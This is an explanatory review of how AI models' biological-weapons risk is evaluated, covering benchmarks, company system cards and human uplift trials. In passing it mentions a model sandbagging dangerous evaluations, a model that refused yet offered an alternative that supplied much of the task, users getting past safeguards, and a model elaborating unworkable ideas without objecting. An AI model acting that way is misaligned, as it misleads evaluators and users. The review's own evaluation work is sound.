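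Whether a model outperforms experts also depends on the test. Developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio on virology troubleshooting. Every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40%, even the much older GPT-4o. The same card includes 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, which models had to answer in their own words. Every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. Both tests were meant to measure laboratory troubleshooting, but either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how the models compared with scientists.

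### Questions closer to laboratory work

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks published in 2024, was simplified in several ways to suit the models of its day. The questions were multiple-choice, and the prompt included any DNA sequence or figure they referred to. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, May 2026) removed many of these aids. Models now have to write their own answers, and often have to find the right paper, patent or database entry first. On the types of task that the two benchmarks share, every model scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version.

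Realism can't explain the whole drop, because most of the questions are new and some are harder in other ways, such as longer protocols. The questions about figures and tables allow a cleaner comparison, since Laurent and colleagues gave the models either the image alone, the whole paper, or nothing, so that they had to find the paper themselves. Scores fell at each step. The models were good at reading a figure but much worse at finding the one they needed. Search tools helped them find papers, but they still struggled to get information out of specialised databases and supplementary files.

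LABBench2 still leaves out physical work, unclear goals, and revising a plan over days or weeks. Its troubleshooting questions are also simpler than real failures. Experts choose an error that would clearly ruin the result and put it into a protocol, and the model has to name a single important error. A real experiment may fail for several reasons at once, or because of a contaminated bottle that no written protocol would mention.

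*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions on work scientists had done. Benchling, which makes record-keeping software for laboratories, had published protocols alongside versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. The researchers turned the differences into 149 tasks, each with a rubric based on what the scientist changed and how that affected later steps. At least two scientists with PhDs and bench experience reviewed each task.

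Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each rubric item 0, 1 or 2, and the items were weighted by importance. If item *i* has weight *wᵢ* and mark *mᵢ*, the score is Σ*wᵢmᵢ* / Σ2*wᵢ*, the share of the available credit that the answer earned. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models did comparatively badly on tasks that required a sense of which approach an expert would think most likely to work.

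The 59.2% score is a share of rubric points, not the share of answers that would have worked. Suppose a rubric has one item of weight 3 and two of weight 1. An answer that earns full marks on everything except one of the weight-1 items scores 80%, but it is useless if omitting that item would ruin the experiment. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test whether the models' advice improved any experiment. They also had no scores from human experts, so we can't tell whether a competent scientist would score higher or lower than 59.2%. The test may understate the models' ability, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult and a model couldn't ask the scientist what equipment was available.

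*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, October 2026), a companion benchmark, gives no partial credit. In most of its tasks, a model has to plan how to build a given piece of DNA from a stock of materials. A simulator then runs the plan, which passes only if it yields the right product and nothing else. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight systems, passed on 27.0% of its attempts at these tasks. In a separate set of tasks, models had to decide which pieces of DNA an experiment needed. On one of these, the systems submitted 39 sets of designs. The first four designs were correct in 38 of them, but all 39 failed because they lacked the fifth, a control without which the experiment couldn't answer the scientist's question.

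Astra solved 36 of the 50 planning tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. How much the extra attempts help depends on whether the user can recognise the plan that works. Checking a plan takes minutes with a good simulator, but an error in a cloning plan may take days or weeks to show up at the bench.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half came with any evidence that they measured what they were said to measure, and in some cases the only evidence was the designers' suggestion that their approach was closer to what users want. About a third compared models with humans, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

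The review covers benchmarks of every kind up to 2024, so its percentages can't be used to judge the newer biology tests. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review is more useful for the faults it identifies. For example, Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam meant to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model would perform with harder numbers. A laboratory question written so that an expert can mark it may likewise be unrepresentative.

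### Why a score can be too high

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a model that can browse the web may look up the answers. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported a lower score for o3 on the protocol questions than it had earlier, after doing more to remove such contamination. Keeping questions private reduces the problem, but outsiders then have to trust the people who hold them.

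An answer that a model looks up during a test can still be relevant to judging danger. The score is worthless if the model finds the test's answer key, but finding an obscure paper that explains the fault is something a user would want it to do. OpenAI treats both as contamination because many of its tests are meant to measure reasoning, but someone assessing the risk of misuse would want to separate them.

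LABBench2 showed that giving a model supplied material and lists of options inflates its scores. Someone whose experiment has failed has no list of possible causes that is guaranteed to include the right one. Benchmarks also leave out the user's mistakes, so researchers run trials in which people use models on questions like these.

None of these tests involves physical work. OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that had been trained not to refuse. They rated it about as good as a specialist at answering knowledge and troubleshooting questions. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and that some of the model's mistakes could have led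 even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. These are opinions, with no control group to check them against, but the experts had read the answers with a beginner in mind.

### Why a score can be too low

Testers may not give a model enough time or computing power. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests, examines a task in which human participants had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model was limited to one million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work longer, so a higher limit might have improved the score.

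Refusals are harder to correct for. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's private test about high-risk human pathogens. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would make the model look ignorant. SecureBio's corrected scores count only the questions a model answered. On that measure, Claude Opus 4 scores higher than GPT-5.5, but on a small and possibly easier sample. A model can also refuse a task and still help with it. In some of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined to help but offered a supposedly safer alternative that supplied much of what the original task required.

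Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and code execution substantially raised scores on several kinds of task. They also found that GPT-5.2 Pro did badly on questions that came with files because its interface wouldn't accept the right file types. When SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, the product apparently changed partway through, and it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches. It then scored below o3 on the remaining questions.

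A model might also underperform on purpose, and testers couldn't distinguish this from inability by the score alone. They can look for suspicious patterns, such as much lower scores on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of the same difficulty, but training that removed dangerous knowledge could also produce that pattern.

For these reasons OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is correct. But the same score can overstate how much a beginner would gain from the model, because the test supplies context and leaves out laboratory work.

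### Ruling danger out and showing it

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer troubleshooting questions when an expert has written them out and supplied all the facts, it is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through the real work, which is harder. A high score doesn't show that a model can give this help, which requires much more than answering such questions.

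To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would give novices serious help towards a weapon. Dangerous models pass the benchmark 95% of the time, and other models pass it half the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 32%.

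| Situation | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Nearly every model passes | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |

The second row shows why elicitation is so important to a claim of safety. If dangerous models often fail because they refused or lacked tools, a failure is weak evidence that a model is safe. In the last row, we learn almost nothing from a pass, because most harmless models pass as well. The virology benchmarks are now closer to that last case. Once every leading model outscores the experts, another high score barely changes the estimate of danger.

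A harder benchmark can restore some of the lost information. If a model usually fails to plan a routine DNA construct, that is some evidence that it can't yet plan a much larger project by itself. It is weaker evidence that the model would fail when working with a person who could spot and fix its mistakes.

Some test makers have changed their aims accordingly. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio has been trying to move beyond asking "does the model know biology" to asking whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Its newer tests give models software tools and multi-step tasks. On one of them, GPT-5.5 and other leading models beat the median human expert. Such tests cover more of the work than a list of questions does, but they still test the model alone.

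### What companies did when they could no longer rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards one level stricter than its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports results from LAB-Bench, virology questions, expert red-teaming and a trial with people, among other tests. Based on these results together, Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons.

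*Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that Anthropic applied the new protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. The company's policy at the time called for them if a model reached the capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that it might not be able to for the next one.

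The new measures included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, as well as classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might relax the protections if further tests showed they weren't needed.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The benchmark results were mixed, as the two troubleshooting tests show. OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better, a build-up of small increases that the Frontier Model Forum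 calls risk creep. OpenAI used the same reasoning in *GPT-5* and gave that model the same precautionary rating.

The two decisions changed what the companies' safety claims depended on. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI's argument that a system was safe relied, for the first time, on its safeguards rather than on the model's limited ability. A benchmark can't test that argument, because testers usually switch off as many safeguards as they can. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without the filter on biological content, and its experts did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around the model's remaining refusals.

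*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. The approach seems sensible when the possible harm is so large and the evidence will take years to collect, but it makes the ratings easy to misread. A "High" rating given as a precaution is a decision about safeguards, and people who cite it as proof that the model gives novices serious help are claiming more than OpenAI did.

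By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic judged that the model does not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

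In September 2026 it reached the same two conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1. The outside reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but were uneasy about the evidence. Most of it came from experts, possibly fewer than ten, who questioned the model and judged its ideas. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

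This is a weaker position than Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 3.7. When automated tests can no longer rule out a danger, the conclusion depends on a few people's judgement of what the model still gets wrong, and other experts might judge differently. Anthropic's response to doubt also seems to have changed. In 2025, it brought in stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. In 2026, it judged that its models had not crossed the higher one, despite admitting to more doubt than before. It had rewritten its policy in between, so the cases aren't strictly comparable. The reviewers' main request was that an outside organisation see the unpublished data behind the CB-2 finding and publish its own conclusions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

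## Trials of written plans and answers, with and without a model

When models outscore experts on automated tests, a company that wants better evidence can run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic began running these trials because it thought a model's usefulness had to be measured against the most accessible alternative, the internet. In most trials about weapons, participants write a plan, a protocol or a set of answers, and experts mark it. A company can finish a written trial before it releases the model, because the trial takes days, while one in a real laboratory takes weeks or months.

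### How a trial works

Researchers first decide who should take part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends that they specify participants' expertise in the field and experience with AI, because either can change how much a model helps. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, wanted people with a little training but no expertise. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) For the biological part of their trial, they required at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology and excluded anyone with a finished degree in the field. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527.

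The researchers then randomly choose who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the people most eager to use chatbots might also be the most capable, and the researchers would mistake their advantage for an effect of the model. When participants work in teams, the researchers should assign whole teams, since someone with the model could otherwise help teammates in the other group.

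Researchers also need to monitor the control arm, because participants who secretly use a chatbot shrink the measured gain. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one. If a quarter of the control arm uses a chatbot, 15% of the whole arm will succeed, and the measured gain will fall from 20 percentage points to 15. Researchers can record activity on their own platform, but they usually can't see what a participant does on a phone.

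The time limit and the training also affect the result, and a trial without training may understate what a practised user would achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying these conditions, including participants' familiarity with the model and the tools that come with it. The guidelines also recommend that researchers use one version of the model throughout, because an update partway through changes what they are measuring.

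Researchers must also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards off estimates what the model could contribute if someone bypassed them or stole the weights. Leaving them on is closer to public use, but if people with the model then do no better than the control group, the reason may be that the model refused to help.

The graders should be blinded, meaning they don't know who had the model. This is hard because models have a recognisable style. In the trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. An experienced grader might guess that the writer of such an answer had a model.

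Finally, the researchers need enough participants. The guidelines suggest planning for a gain of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Under the guidelines, a new claim is well supported only if p is below 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 200 trials. A trial would need roughly 170 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Even Gupta and colleagues, with 527 participants, had only about 45 in each group for each type of weapon.

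### The first trials found little

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a trial in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts judged how viable the plans were, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about two trials out of three.

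The teams used public versions of models from the summer of 2023, which sometimes refused to help. The trial had only seven teams in one group and eight in the other, so a gain would have had to be about one and a half standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. The result is fair evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not greatly improve the teams' plans, but weak evidence against a moderate improvement.

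The same month, OpenAI published the larger trial whose scores Walsh treated as probabilities. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology. The experts with model access used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often than the public one. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant.

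Critics disputed that description. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures, and each added comparison raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. With five independent measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of five measures would need p < 0.01. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts' gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate in a safety test, where missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

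Vaccaro and colleagues take a similar view of uplift trials in general, warning that strict corrections can hide real risks. They ask researchers to publish results both with and without the corrections. They would keep the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to worry about. The guidelines' threshold of 0.005 instead guards against reporting an effect that isn't there. A company that adopted this stricter threshold without a much larger sample could very easily report that its model made no significant difference.

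Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests as a better way to support claims of safety. Researchers decide in advance how large a gain would be harmless, then check whether the whole range of plausible gains lies below that limit. If OpenAI's gain of 0.88 had been exactly on the border of significance, its 95% confidence interval would have run from 0 to 1.76. A company that regarded one point as the largest harmless gain could not have claimed safety on that evidence, whichever significance threshold it used. A significant result wouldn't have shown danger either, because nobody knew how much an extra point out of 10 would help an attacker.

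### Anthropic's planning trials

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI developers with a human uplift trial. Anthropic described its trial in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

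The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. The uplift for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53-fold under the same rubric.

Before the trial, Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of fivefold or more would add significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so the fivefold threshold was impossible to reach, because even perfect scores for everyone with the model would have given a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of at least 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75. An average score of 70% with the model would have reached the 2.8-fold threshold.

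Opus 4 stayed under the lower limit, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out needing its ASL-3 safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that ASL-3 was meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic's caution was sensible given the size of the trial. It reported scores for the control and Opus 4 groups, each with a margin of 13 points. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the limit of 2.8.

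None of the plans would have worked, because every participant in every group made at least one critical error. In the form that the guidelines recommend, Anthropic's finding would be that, among small groups of contractors with up to two days, access to Opus 4 without safeguards raised the average mark for a written plan from 25% with basic internet resources to 63%. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also depend on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence.

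### Biologists writing a virus protocol

Anthropic later replaced the contractors with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence, and gave them a narrower task. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus by a published method. In the 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, the group with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control group.

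For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic based its threshold on fatal errors. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", and failing any one gate meant the whole procedure would fail. Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if people with the model failed fewer than 1.8 gates on average.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of people or runs | Average critical failures out of 18 |
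|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet, but secondary accounts differ on how much better. One reading of Anthropic's chart gives average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives 0.27 for the control group, which would make the ratio 2.4. The discrepancy may arise because the chart also covers the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group.

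The critical failures are more informative than either ratio. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, the same as the best written with Opus 4.6. If failures were independent and equally likely at each of the 18 gates, an average of 4.3 would mean that each gate had a 76% chance of being right and the whole protocol had a 0.7% chance. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures, the whole protocol would have a 15% chance. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

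The table also shows how noisy these small trials are. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task. The schedule may also have mattered, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. And with only ten people, one or two weak biologists could move the average.

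In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic would have treated even one plan as notable if graders had judged it credible, substantially improved by the model, and clearly different from results with earlier models. No plan met that standard. The exercise had no control group, so the graders had to guess how much the model contributed.

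Some of the remaining errors came from how the model dealt with its users. The graders found cases where a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it in detail without objecting. Specialists who tested the model separately said it favoured complicated methods over simple ones and stated speculation as confidently as established fact. These faults would most harm people who can't spot a bad idea themselves. According to Anthropic, experts in the field could consistently construct largely feasible plans, so the failures were not due to an impossible task.

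### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, covered far more kinds of task. They used eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants did all the work on a computer. Those with access to AI could use several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control group used web search with Google's AI answers switched off.

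Two separate groups of novices took part. Ten people without a science background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between working with the models and without them. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in talent, but anything they learned from a model on one task could help them on the next one without it, which would make the models' effect look smaller. The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the coding and longer problems, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the models.

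Over all the tasks, the researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. The effect is large by either measure, though novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. Results varied a great deal between tasks:

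| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The task set in the last row was the only one of the eight in which the models did not help. The researchers suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so people with only the internet could concentrate on understanding it instead of finding it. If so, much of the models' value on such a problem comes from locating the right source, and they add little for someone who already has it. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the comparison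 can't show whether this explanation is right.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, though not with a language model. An expert with a whole day, or with the same models, might have done much better.

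The results for the written questions depend on only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so the average novice would probably get less from the same tools. Participants knew when they had the models. Most of those who did the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers argue that this pay arrangement gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had only a search engine, which could have widened the gap between answers with and without a model.

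Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because 89.6% of people with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this figure, which is based on what participants wrote and so would include anyone who had difficulty but didn't mention it. Many of the questions also had legitimate scientific uses, and a model might answer those while refusing a request for a weapon.

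### What the model knows and what the user gets from it

Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so these novices submitted fewer correct answers than the models could have given them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of people alone, people with a model, and the model alone, which shows how large this loss is. Suppose people score 10% without the model and 40% with it, and the model scores 60% alone. The uplift is 30 points. The 20-point gap between people with the model and the model alone comes from knowledge that users failed to get from the model or chose not to believe. Better training for users might recover some of those points.

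In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 83% of the novices with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when answers from different models conflicted. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some of the checking replaced right answers with wrong ones. Novices were overconfident both with and without models. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without.

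The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful for open-ended problems. But a few participants found the full questions online, and the researchers stopped that part of the study early. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from finding the answers.

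On a written test, a novice can easily match the model's score by copying its answer, so the model's own score is a reasonable estimate of what a trusting user would achieve. In Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview, the model alone made slightly fewer critical errors than biologists made with its help. Copying is much less useful in a real project, where nobody has written out the question.

### Writing a plan and improving one

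In most trials, participants start from scratch, but a real attacker might already have a draft. Gupta and colleagues call a model's help in writing a new plan generative uplift, and its help in improving an existing plan revisionist uplift. To measure both, they divided participants into three groups. The first group planned without a model on the first day and revised the same plan with a model on the second. The other two groups worked for only one day, one without a model and one with it.

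The researchers estimated generative uplift by comparing plans written with the model on the first day against all the plans written without it. They estimated revisionist uplift by comparing each revised plan with its first draft. The scenario, weapon and budget were fixed, and each plan's aim was to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to acquire and move nuclear material. Four to six blinded experts marked each plan for accuracy, completeness and the likelihood of success at each stage.

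The "threshold exceedance" in the paper's title refers to rules that the researchers set before collecting the data. They called uplift material only if, for both generative and revisionist uplift, at least one measure improved by at least 10% of its range and the improvement was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also checked how often the model gave expert-level instruction, and whether the experts' estimates of success exceeded a level derived from the record of real attempts. OpenAI's gain of 0.88 on a 10-point scale would have fallen just short of the 10% threshold, while Opus 4's gain of 38 percentage points would have been well above it.

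Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model and found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the least uplift for biology. Experts rated 69% of the sampled conversations about chemical weapons and 19% of those about biology as expert-level or better, but good instruction did not reliably lead to a better plan. After the company retrained the model and updated its content filter, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a repeat test.

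The distinction between the two kinds of uplift is useful, and in at least one field the two estimates moved significantly in opposite directions. But the trial can't cleanly measure revisionist uplift, because the people who revised their plans had both a model and an extra day. They might have improved their plans in that time with only a search engine. A fourth group, revising without the model, would have shown how much the extra day helped on its own.

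The rule is also so strict that it could hide a danger. A model that was excellent at repairing existing plans but no help in starting one would not count as giving material uplift, even though it might be what a group with a nearly workable plan needed. The Bonferroni correction makes the rule even stricter. Because these choices protect against false alarms, a finding of material uplift deserves more weight than a finding of none.

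### Why the later effects are larger

Between 2024 and 2026 the reported effects grew from a statistically insignificant mark out of 10 to a doubling or quadrupling of scores. The trials differed in several ways at once:

| Trial | Participants | Safeguards | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | On | Viability of an attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Reduced for the experts | Accuracy of answers, out of 10 | Up 0.88 and 0.25, not significant |
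| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Off | Marks for an attack plan | 25% to 63% with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | On | Accuracy on eight task sets | About 5% to 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 novices | Pre-release model | Expert ratings of attack plans | Material uplift in one field of four |

Removing safeguards can't be the main explanation. OpenAI's experts gained less than one mark even with a model that refused less, while the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues improved greatly using models with their safeguards on. Refusals may have reduced the effect in RAND's trial, where the teams asked openly about an attack.

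Better models are a more convincing explanation. Anthropic's trials give the most direct evidence, because they used the same Deloitte rubric for three models, and uplift rose from 1.53-fold with Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53-fold with Opus 4. The groups were tiny, but a rise is unsurprising given how much models improved on biology benchmarks over those years.

The choice of outcome probably explains much of the rest. The largest effects are in accuracy on questions and in scores that give partial credit. When experts have judged whether a whole plan would work, the effects have been small or absent. Anthropic's 2025 trial found both in the same plans, as scores rose 2.5-fold but no plan was free of critical errors. Gupta and colleagues also found no material uplift in biological planning, with a newer model than RAND had and about 140 people for biology alone. Their result could differ from Anthropic's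 for more than one reason, since their model may have been weaker in biology than Claude and their rule was strict.

Current models clearly help people write better answers about dangerous biology, but the trials don't show whether they help anyone write a plan that would work. Researchers could test this more directly by giving some participants a model from 2023 and others a current one, with safeguards off for both, and having the same blinded graders score each plan and record its fatal errors. The participants would also need to be skilled enough to write a workable plan some of the time. If every plan in every group contains a fatal error, the trial can't detect an increase in the chance of success from 1% to 3%.

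## Trials in a physical laboratory

A plan that looks sound may fail in the laboratory, and graders can only estimate whether it would. Some researchers have therefore given novices real equipment, with and without a model, and checked whether their experiments worked. Such trials are rare, and Hong and colleagues describe the earlier public ones as either short or pilots with at most ten people.

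### A pilot with ten people

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report one of these pilots in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over about three days, each person had to get laboratory bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it.

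On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished all three days' work, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. An instrument then detected the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as three to one in about a quarter of such trials. With groups this small, even three successes against none would not have been statistically significant. A specialist also gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, which let the researchers observe more of the procedure but gave the control arm help that an isolated novice wouldn't have. Most of the control arm eventually finished, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift.

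Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record successes and mistakes at many points in the procedure and watch how people use the model.

By observing volunteers, the researchers found two problems that a success rate would have missed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. They found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The o1 model largely avoided this error, but some volunteers said its answers were so long that reading them slowed their work. The researchers also saw a possible safeguard in the red-button problem, since a model could refuse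 to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would also inconvenience students.

Watching participants closely can't show whether the people with the model did better because of it. People differ, which makes conclusions from small groups less reliable and is a good reason to randomise large ones. The researchers' rule of thumb is to give the model to about 100 people if a dedicated attacker would have a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the study can catch successes that happen 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a single success wouldn't show that the model was responsible.

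They also recommend combining the two approaches, which seems more promising. Researchers would run one or more large trials, find exactly where the model helped or misled people, and turn those points into automated tests for later models.

### The design of the 2025 trial

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the Boston area from June to August 2025. Their 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biology or a related science. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

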